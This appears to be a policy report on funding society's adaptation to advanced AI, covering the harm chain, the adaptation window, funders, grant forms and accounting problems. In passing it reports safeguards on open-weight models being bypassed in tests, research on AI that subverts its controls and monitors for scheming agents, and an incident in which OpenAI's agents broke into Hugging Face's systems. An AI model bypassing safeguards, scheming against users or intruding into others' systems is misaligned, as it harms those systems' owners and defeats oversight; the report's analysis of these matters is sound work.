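# Funding Society's Adaptation to Advanced AI

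## What adaptation to AI means and why it needs funding

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means changing society, rather than the AI itself, so that a given AI capability does less harm once many people have it. A hospital adapts when it installs backup power in case a cyberattack takes down the grid. A legislature adapts when it criminalizes the use of faked video to interfere in elections.

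*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) distinguishes adaptation from capability-modifying interventions, which change which AI capabilities developers build or who can use them. Examples of these interventions include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers or holding back its release. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given. If a million people can use a model that writes convincing fraud emails, adaptation is anything that lowers the expected damage without changing the model or the number of people who have it. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Preparation receives about 27% of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate cited in the paper.

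Some adaptation happens without a plan, as when pedestrians learned to be careful around cars. But pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom also fell because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, which somebody had to design and pay for. Measures to reduce the harm from smoking came decades after that harm was widely understood.

### The causal chain

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, fraud that uses messages written for a particular victim.

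A company develops a general-purpose model that writes fluent emails (development). The model becomes available to many users, including a cybercriminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to mass-produce messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into sensitive files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and more people die as a result (impact).

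Capability-modifying interventions come before the development and diffusion steps. The developer could train the model to refuse such requests, or offer it only through its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut off customers. Adaptation covers the rest of the chain and takes three forms:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or costlier. The manufacturer can hide the names and contact details of its staff, so that the criminal has nobody to write to. A credible threat of prison also belongs here: the punishment comes after the crime, but the deterrent works before it.
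- **Defence** accepts that the messages will arrive and tries to make them fail. The company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspect emails, and limit sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- **Remedy** accepts that the criminal has got in and limits what follows. The company can plant false documents among the real ones. The government can make it less attractive for engineers to go and work for the foreign state, which may need their know-how to make use of the files.

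A simple product shows how the three fit together:

expected harm = number of harmful uses × chance that a use succeeds × average damage per success

Avoidance lowers the number of harmful uses, defence lowers the chance that each one succeeds, and remedy lowers the damage from those that do. In a hypothetical case where criminals make 1,000 phishing attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000, the annual loss is $10 million. Halving any one factor cuts the loss to $5 million, and halving all three cuts it to $1.25 million. Modest improvements at all three points can therefore be worth as much as a very large improvement at one, and may be cheaper. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit because attackers respond. If fewer messages succeed and AI makes messages almost free, a criminal can send more of them.

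The chain also applies to harm that nobody intends. For example, institutions might hand more and more decisions to AI because it looks efficient, until no human can effectively oversee the most important ones. Avoidance would mean limiting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. Defence would mean human sign-off and audits, and remedy would mean having the power to remove a harmful AI decision-maker. Bernardi and colleagues offer such lists as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that any item works, so funders still have to find out whether they do.

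### Resilience as the capacity to adapt

One round of measures is not enough because the technology keeps changing, so the paper describes a cycle of three steps. Society first identifies and assesses the risks from advanced AI. It then finds and compares possible responses. Finally, it carries out the suitable ones and measures whether they work, and the cycle begins again with the risks that remain. The paper uses "resilience" to mean society's capacity to keep running this cycle. A country with good defenses against AI-written phishing could therefore still have little resilience if nobody there is looking for new threats.

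Each step needs people and institutions. To spot a risk early, someone has to gather information before a model exists (reports of very large training runs, for example), before its release (tests for dangerous capabilities), during its use, and after incidents. This is harder for AI than it was for smoking or climate change, because AI's part in a given harm is often indirect. Early information can still be useful. In the paper's example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, decided to invest in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

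The final step can fail even when experts agree on what to do. Government, industry and the public may not share the experts' understanding, the responsible bodies may lack money or technical skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Delay is also harmful where damage is hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of labour market disruption leading to social instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

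### Why limits on AI leave a gap

Their case for adaptation starts from the growing number of developers. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more and smaller actors every year, perhaps eventually including private individuals. Developers also differ in what they are willing to release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes some American companies slowing releases over security risks while Chinese companies press ahead.

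Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out, users find ways around them, small teams can strip them from a downloaded model, and thieves can steal a model. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor, whose own safeguarded models resisted the same attacks in their tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

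The remaining reason is that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A model with no knowledge of virology is less helpful to a would-be bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a disease. Open-weight models have their own benefits, such as private hosting and independent research. The better society can withstand misuse, the more of these benefits it can safely keep.

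### The adaptation window

A new AI capability usually appears first at one leading developer. The adaptation window is the time between then and when the capability becomes widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and explains why it always closes. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it drops quickly. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is one such fixed level. Governments can monitor the few companies at the frontier, but they can't monitor everyone who might soon have a model with that ability.

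Prices give one measure of how fast this happens. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so defenders lose ground fastest in the months just after they learn of a threat.

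Other methods give very different numbers. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper on the same question, cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason at length and the extra text they use outweighs the savings from lower prices. This is a serious problem for forecasts of the cost of ordinary office work, but it seems to matter less for hacking, where AISI measured the cost per solved task directly. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a later model of comparable skill, cost $0.28.

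The lag of open-weight models is a more direct measure of the window, because anybody can download them, whereas a cheap model may still be behind a company's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The testers used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. The networks have no active defenders, so the results are a better measure of the gap between models than of the danger to a well-guarded company.

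Later estimates are similar. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a lag of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity in October, but warned that some scores come from only a few tests. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months across capabilities generally. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model whose developer published the weights in November performed comparably to a closed model from June. The gap had stayed roughly the same, but the models anyone could download had become much more capable. Models small enough to run on a home computer lag further behind, by a year or less according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

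One such window opened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company restricted the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index still scores it slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165, so the window may not have fully closed. Even so, five months is very little time to fix 10,000 flaws and get the fixes onto users' machines. Even a published fix carries a risk until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet shipped to users and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

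Toner sees two ways to get more time. Developers and governments can delay wide release for a while, as Anthropic did, or they can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Her suggestions for using the time include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive software with the best models, and stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. Most of these take longer than half a year, and Toner accepts that there may sometimes be too little time. In 2026, preparation was not moving fast enough. In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. At the time, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) found that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk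 were holding preparations back.

### Why private spending falls short

Companies already pay for a good deal of adaptation. An arms manufacturer, for example, buys anti-phishing training because a break-in would harm it. But companies have less reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people.

Much of the work of adapting to AI is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who did not pay. For example, a flaw in a free piece of software used by 10,000 firms might cost $200,000 to find and fix, and fixing it might save each firm $1,000 on average. The repair would be worth $10 million to the firms together, but no single firm would have a reason to pay for it, and each would rather wait for another to do so. The same problem applies to threat forecasts, incident databases and research into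 which defences work.

Even a firm that protects only itself tends to spend less on security than would be best for society. In the spear-phishing example, the manufacturer loses some trade secrets, but people outside the firm die because a foreign state has copied the weapon. A firm that weighs only its own losses will buy only as much security as those losses justify.

Some organisations could not afford to adapt even if they would benefit. A small hospital or a town's water utility has few security staff and little spare money. A critic of open release says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Weak security at these organisations also puts the people who depend on them at risk.

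AISI gives a version of this argument as a reason for its own work on the subject. In *Navigating the uncharted*, it assigns government the job of developing mitigations "that may not otherwise happen". Bernardi and colleagues likewise point to the need for institutions that can resolve collective action problems. Neither estimates the shortfall, so the argument supports spending more than the market would but does not establish how much more.

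The paper recommends that governments, philanthropists and private entities set aside enough funding for adaptation, and do so in time. It names three uses for the money: supporting third-party organisations that build resilience, paying existing institutions to carry out adaptation, and founding new institutions for needs particular to AI. These needs include red-teaming society, which means testing how its institutions and infrastructure hold up against AI-enabled attack or failure, and applying defensive AI, which means using AI systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

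## Who pays, and in what form

Money for adaptation to AI comes from governments, AI companies, foundations whose wealth is in those companies, and other philanthropies. Several of the largest private sums announced by late 2026 trace back to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Much of that money has been promised but not yet paid, and a good part of it will go to things other than adaptation.

### The funders

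Government spending on adaptation is the hardest to measure because most of it isn't labelled as adaptation. A health ministry that replaces old hospital computers makes AI-enabled attacks less damaging, whether or not that was the aim. Governments also fund some work explicitly because of AI. AISI has given grants for research into society's exposure to AI, and in 2025 the US agencies DARPA and ARPA-H awarded $8.5 million in final prizes for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

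The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm and owns a large share of it, is the main example of a foundation with AI wealth. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants were far smaller, at $7.6 million in 2024 (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026) and about $41 million in 2025.

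This kind of giving could grow a lot. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure is a modelled projection, and Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The $40 billion also covers giving to all causes, so very little of it might go to adaptation.

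Adaptation funding that depends on AI valuations could also shrink when society needs it most. If cheap open-weight models took customers from the leading developers, the developers' shares would fall just as dangerous capabilities were spreading faster. OpenAI's revenue growth has already slowed. EconoTimes reported revenue of about $50 billion a year in November, unchanged from two months earlier, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's projections.

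Other philanthropies have announced smaller amounts. Humanity AI (2026) is a $500 million, five-year pool whose founding partners include the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations. It supports US work on subjects such as education, jobs and culture. In September it opened a $10 million call for community-led projects. Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for projects on health and economic outcomes in a world that AI has transformed, according to a listing in fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026).

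Through a third call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the foundation and Macroscopic Ventures are offering around $10 million for work on how countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan can help make AI safer. Applications closed on 23 October, and the funders promised final decisions within eight weeks.

AI companies mostly give access to their own products. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships for the defenders of essential services. The company's research funding is much smaller. In November, its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* pledged $2 million for work on measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children.

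The table lists the main sums with a published amount. Some rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money more than once.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | No timetable | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Pledge |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | One year from March 2026 | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience, communities | Planned spending, mainly grants |
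| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | In preparation in June 2026 | AI resilience | Grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | 2026 | Community nonprofits | Unrestricted grants |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | From September 2026 | Cyber defence of essential services | Mostly in-kind |
| OpenAI and other investors | $30 million and $15 million | Late 2025 | Two biodefence startups | Equity |
| OpenAI | $2 million | From November 2026 | AI and children | Research funding |
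| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years | AI in the public interest | Pooled grants |
| Coefficient Giving | $10–30 million | Call closed August 2026 | Health and economic outcomes | Grants of up to $10 million |
| Astralis and Macroscopic | About $10 million | Call closed October 2026 | Role of middle powers | Grants, mostly $100,000 to $2 million |
| Hewlett Foundation | $3.4 million | Announced 2026 | AI and biosecurity | Research grant |
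| DARPA and ARPA-H | $8.5 million | 2025 | Automated software repair | Prizes |

### What each form of money suits

The recipient of an unrestricted grant decides how to use the money. The OpenAI Foundation makes such grants through its People-First AI Fund. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 US nonprofits that will share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, and can use any AI tool or none. An unrestricted grant suits an organisation whose work changes with the threat, because the organisation can move staff to a new problem without asking permission. But the funder has trouble finding out what its money achieved.

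A restricted grant pays for one agreed project. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a Hewlett Foundation grant to a University of Virginia team examining how well AI benchmark scores track real-world abilities in biology laboratories. The funder knows what work it is supporting and can check that it gets done. But the plan can go out of date. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so a two-year study may describe models that few people still use.

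Under a research contract, the funder acts more like a customer. It specifies a product, such as a sensor for airborne viruses, and pays as the contractor reaches agreed milestones. This works well for a public body that knows what it needs and will use the result itself, but badly for open questions, because nobody can write the specification. Public procurement may also take longer than the adaptation window.

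A prize pays only for success. This suited the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA and ARPA-H, because the organisers could plant flaws in software and count how many each team found and fixed. The winning team received $4 million. A prize funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed or which method will work. But competitors who fail must cover their own costs, which small nonprofits can rarely afford, and prize money does not by itself keep a system running after the contest.

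An equity investment buys part of a company. The Miami Herald lists two by OpenAI, $30 million in Valthos, a threat-detection startup, in October 2025 and $15 million in Red Queen Bio, which works on biological risks, a month later. The $30 million was Valthos's whole funding round, which included other investors, so OpenAI invested less than that. Equity suits products that customers will pay for, but a free database of AI incidents needs a grant because it has no sales from which to repay an investor. Equity also makes spending harder to compare, because investors may get their money back and grantmakers will not.

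In-kind credits let recipients use a company's own product free, up to a stated dollar value. OpenAI launched a cybersecurity grant programme with $1 million. In February 2026 it shifted the programme towards wide use of its models and committed $10 million in credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the value of the credits may differ from what they cost OpenAI to provide. If, for example, each dollar of credit cost the company 40 cents, the $10 million would cost it $4 million, and less if some recipients never used their share.

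Credits may also be worth less to recipients than their stated price. As AISI's hacking tests showed, another model of similar skill may do the same work for a small fraction of the price. Prices also fall quickly. At the 13-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye measured, work that uses $1 million of credits this year would cost about $77,000 next year. Credits are most useful to an organisation that has skilled staff but lacks computing power. A small hospital often needs somebody to install the fixes more than it needs computing power.

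Unlike all of these forms, a levy is compulsory, so it doesn't rely on a funder choosing to pay. Under US Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund, leading AI companies would contribute to costs such as retraining workers and upgrading infrastructure. Levies suit work that has to continue year after year, such as monitoring for outbreaks, because the income doesn't depend on a donor's continued interest. They also stop each company from leaving its rivals to pay.

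Even a 1% levy on OpenAI's revenue would bring in about $500 million a year, nearly four times the AI resilience grants that its foundation was preparing in June. But a US levy on revenue would largely miss a Chinese company that publishes an open-weight model and earns little in America, even though that model may add as much to the danger as a paid one. Companies could also pass the cost on to customers, and a legislature could later spend the money on something else.

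### From pledge to spending

Money for adaptation passes through four stages. A funder pledges money when it announces a plan to give, often before choosing any recipients. It commits the money when it approves a grant to a particular organisation, and pays when it transfers the money, often in yearly instalments. The money can start to reduce harm only in the fourth stage, when the recipient spends it on staff, equipment or services.

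In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, without a time frame. Its chair, Bret Taylor, gave the first timetable in March 2026, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. He expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, including early investments toward the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take more than 25 years to meet its pledge, because some of the money goes to jobs and communities, which the pledge does not cover. But Taylor described this as the start of a quick expansion, so the pace may well increase.

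In June, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would announce them soon. The next overall figures came in December, after the New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing. A Chinese account of the news, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The Foundation had therefore approved enough grants to meet its yearly target early, but had not yet paid out that much.

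These totals cover every programme, and resilience may be a small part of them. Other announcements show where some of the money went:

- $100 million for a first round of life sciences grants in April
- more than $125 million for scientific datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced in September
- $50 million for the People-First AI Fund, which counts toward the $1 billion, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*
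- a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services with AI

Together with the $130 million for resilience, these come to about $455 million. Some of the rest may be grants for jobs and the economy, which have their own programme. If the resilience grants stayed near the June figure, they would make up about 13% of everything the Foundation approved.

The OpenAI Foundation has published little about who received its AI resilience grants. On 1 October, the latest AI resilience news on its home page was still Zaremba's June essay. In early November, its news page had headlines on cities, community groups, health data and farming, but none on a list of resilience grants. At least one recipient, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has announced its own award. It is getting $17.2 million for the early-warning work it describes in *building a three day early warning*.

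Nor has the Foundation said how it divides the money among its four resilience areas. Zaremba describes them in words only:

- **Bio-resilience** covers measures that work against many different pathogens. They include keeping dangerous materials and equipment from malicious actors, detecting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures.
- **Cyber-resilience** is mainly for important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves as quickly as large companies can.
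- **AI model safety** pays for independent evaluation, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend.
- **AI's impact on young people** starts with independent research to guide families, schools and product designers.

Taylor's list in March had only three of the four priorities. Zaremba added the fourth, cyber-resilience, in June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This suggests the Foundation can change its priorities within a few months, which is useful when the adaptation window is about that long.

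The Foundation's giving seems more likely to be limited by a shortage of staff than by a lack of wealth. In March it was still hiring its finance and operations chiefs and looking for an executive director. The $1 billion it approved is about 0.6% of its holdings, although those are in shares, which it has to turn into cash before it can pay large grants.

Figures for the last stage, what recipients have spent, are missing. Spending is probably well below the amount paid. A hypothetical three-year grant of $15 million might be approved in June and paid in equal yearly instalments. By December the recipient would have received $5 million, but if it needed four months to hire a team, it might have spent less than $1 million. News reports could accurately describe this grant as $15 million, $5 million or less than $1 million, depending on the stage they count.

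### Which grants count as adaptation

Many funders put adaptation and AI safety research under one heading. By definition, a grant funds adaptation if it would reduce harm without changing the AI or how widely it spreads. A system for detecting disease outbreaks qualifies, but research on training models to be honest does not, because it works by changing the model.

By this test, the OpenAI Foundation's bio-resilience and cyber-resilience work is adaptation, and most of its model safety work is not. The research on young people is adaptation if it helps schools decide when to use chatbots, but a capability-modifying intervention if it leads developers to redesign them. Some adaptation falls outside the resilience programme. Zaremba notes that AI's economic effects belong to the broader resilience agenda, but the Foundation handles them separately because of their scale. The People-First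 AI Fund and the cities partnership mainly help organisations use AI, which may or may not leave anyone better protected.

Coefficient Giving's grants are similarly mixed. One $36 million grant went to Redwood Research, which does safety research on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards. Stan reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Society learns what to adapt to partly by investigating incidents, so a grant for safety research also paid for skills that helped with adaptation.

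In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the grantmaker Coefficient Giving says it has funded Cybench, a test of models' hacking skills, and Epoch AI's public data on AI progress. Both help with the first step of the resilience cycle, spotting risks early, though neither protects anyone directly. Coefficient Giving has also supported Theorem, whose tools help prove that AI-written code is correct. These tools are closer to adaptation because they could make software safer whichever model wrote it.

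Individual funds contain the same mixture. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, runs the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects that include monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users and a tool for detecting engineered proteins that mimic biological threats. The Astralis and Macroscopic call also mostly falls outside adaptation because its main aim is to give more countries a say in how AI develops, but it could strengthen the public bodies that adaptation relies on.

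### Why no reliable total exists

Adding up the world's spending on adaptation to AI risks double counting. A dollar of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants can appear in the $25 billion pledge, the $1 billion plan and the $130 million of grants, and a joint programme can appear in each partner's accounts. A total may also mix cash with other resources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation are together providing $15 million in "combined funding and resources" for mathematicians who review AI-produced research, a figure that doesn't separate cash from other support.

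Programme names are also an unreliable guide to what counts as adaptation. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* describes grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and societal resilience, two aims that overlap only in part. General spending is a bigger problem. If a hospital spends $2 million a year on security and raises this to $2.5 million because of AI, the extra $500,000 is clearly adaptation. The original $2 million also protects against AI-enabled attacks, but the hospital would have spent it anyway. Across a whole country's cybersecurity and health budgets, the choice between counting all such spending and counting only the increase would affect the total far more than any grant in the table.

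This affects the comparison with climate change. The OECD's 27% for adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues cite, is a share of the climate funding that richer countries provide or raise for developing ones, not of all climate spending. The OECD can calculate it because governments report their projects in agreed categories, which AI funders don't have.

A rough attempt at an equivalent figure for AI shows how much depends on definitions. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for reducing climate risk came to between $9 billion and $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. Suppose that $600 million went to making AI itself safer, and compare it with three possible amounts for adaptation:

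- If only the $17.2 million SecureBio grant counts, adaptation receives about 3% of the combined total.
- If all $130 million of the Foundation's resilience grants count, the share is about 18%.
- If OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised access and support counts as well, it is about 65%.

None of these is a real estimate, because they mix different years, leave out governments and most companies, and count promises as payments. Depending on which one a reader chose, AI adaptation would look either badly neglected or far better funded than climate adaptation.

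The climate figure still shows that a field with decades of experience pays for both prevention and preparation, and that preparation can take a substantial share, but it doesn't establish the right share for AI. Climate adaptation deals with warming that builds up over decades, while the adaptation window for an AI capability can be less than a year. This shorter window may be a reason to spend more on adaptation, because there is so little time to prepare, or equally to spend more on slowing the capability's spread, because some defences will take too long to build at any price.

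## Grants to independent organisations, and their conditions

Resilience organisations help society adapt to AI and are independent of governments and AI developers. One looks for new viruses in sewage, and another teaches older people about AI. Many depend on grants.

Independent organisations can fill gaps that developers and governments leave. A developer can test its own model, but the public has good reason to doubt the results. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe partly through independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. A government agency can be impartial, but it mostly works within one country, and companies may hesitate to tell a regulator about their failures. An independent organisation can bring several countries and rival companies together, and it can build a prototype before any public body is ready to buy one.

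An independent organisation can't force anyone to act on its findings, and it needs funders willing to keep paying. The terms of a grant therefore affect what the organisation does and how far others can trust it.

### How a grant works

A grant starts with either an open call for proposals or a private conversation. An open call can reach groups the funder has never heard of, but most applicants get nothing for their work. Negotiating with one organisation suits a large technical project but can take a long time. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio first spoke to a member of OpenAI's staff in May 2025 and announced its grant 15 months later, in August 2026. Open-weight models now catch up with the best closed models at hacking in less than half that time.

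The funder chooses the recipients, sometimes with outside help, and signs an agreement with them on how they may use the money. Some agreements tie later payments to milestones, such as hiring a team or processing a certain number of samples. This limits the funder's losses if the project fails, but a recipient waiting for each instalment may struggle to offer its staff long contracts.

Finally, the recipient reports what it did. It can easily count the people who attended a course, but showing that the course prevented any harm is much harder.

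### The Societal Resilience Fund

An early example is the Societal Resilience Fund, which Microsoft and OpenAI launched in May 2024 with $2 million. The aim was to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI in a year when two billion people were due to vote. Microsoft (2024) named four recipients:

- **Older Adults Technology Services (OATS)**, part of the American retirement organisation AARP, planned a training programme for people over 50. OATS put its share at $450,000.
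- **The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity**, which maintains a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from, planned a campaign to explain such labels to the public.
- **International IDEA**, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, planned training for election authorities, civil society and the media.
- **Partnership on AI**, a nonprofit, planned to update its guidelines on AI-generated media.

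Most of this is adaptation, because it prepares people for deceptive content without changing the models that produce it. The Partnership on AI guidelines are a partial exception, since they also cover how developers should build their tools.

International IDEA held the first training event in its series in Kuala Lumpur in November 2024, according to its *AI Literacy for Electoral Actors*. Another followed in Johannesburg in April 2025, and the series finished that year, according to its *Building electoral resilience from Africa to Latin America for the artificial-intelligence era*. Altogether, the fund helped pay for training and discussions with election authorities from more than 70 countries, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* reports.

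International IDEA's training reached many countries for the money, since at most $1.55 million was left for all the recipients other than OATS. But the first event took place after most of the 2024 elections, so the training could only help with later ones. The number of countries also doesn't show whether officials became better at handling a faked video. International IDEA could have tested this by giving trained and untrained officials the same simulated fake and comparing their responses.

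### Three later designs

The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, which makes unrestricted grants, is much larger. Only nonprofits with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million were eligible for its first open call, in 2025. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000. A youth orchestra in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, and proposed to explore an app that would match a conductor's comments to recordings of rehearsals.

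The OpenAI Foundation awarded the last $9.5 million of that year's fund on its board's recommendations rather than through the open call. It named six recipients, five of them in health. The average grant was about $1.6 million, eight times the open-call average. In its $50 million round of 2026, the Foundation focused on community support services, the arts and local journalism.

The policy grants that OpenAI, the company, announced in August 2026 are narrower. Fourteen projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The projects run for six months and will report their results in 2027. OpenAI's announcement gives the $1 million credit limit as a total for all the projects, but Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reported it as the limit for each project, which would allow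 a total of $14 million.

Humanity AI, the pooled fund of American foundations, offers $10 million through its *Open Call for Proposals*, in grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. Communities affected by AI must lead the projects, which can cover education, work or culture. The fund plans to pay at the start of the grant where it can, so that recipients can hire early. It has not divided the money between small and large grants in advance, so it could make from 10 to 133 awards.

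| Programme | Amount | Grants | Average grant | Success rate | Mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal Resilience Fund, 2024 | $2 million | 4 named | $500,000 if only these four | – | Adaptation |
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 open call | $40.5 million | 208 | $195,000 | About 7% | AI use and general support |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 | $307,000 | – | AI use and general support |
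| OpenAI policy projects, 2026 | $1 million, plus credits | 14 | $71,000 in cash | Under 3.5% | A mixture |
| Humanity AI open call, 2026 | $10 million | 10 to 133 possible | $75,000 to $1 million allowed | – | Adaptation, some AI development |

The success rates come from about 3,000 applications to the 2025 People-First fund and more than 400 to the policy programme. A low rate may mean that the funder can choose from many good ideas, but applicants bear the cost of competing. If each application took $1,000 worth of staff time, the policy applicants would have spent more than $400,000 to compete for $1 million in cash, while the People-First applicants would have spent about $3 million to compete for $40.5 million. Small grants therefore need short application forms, or an invitation to a few likely candidates.

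The size of the grant also limits what a funder can reasonably expect. In many organisations, $71,000 would pay for little more than one experienced researcher for six months. One of the 14 recipients, the Windfall Trust, plans to expand a network of working groups on AI and economic policy that covers the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. An average grant could pay for only a small part of that, so it would be hard to tell which results came from OpenAI's money.

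### Which of these grants pay for adaptation

The People-First AI Fund mostly helps nonprofits use AI or do their existing work. That can be valuable. The OpenAI Foundation describes a North Carolina group that used AI in back-office work to help rural schools, which then tripled the number of students receiving mental health services. But this doesn't protect anyone from an AI capability. The grants to newsrooms may do more to protect people, since a newsroom with more reporters may be quicker to expose a faked video. Because the grants are unrestricted, nobody can say in advance how much of the money will go to such work.

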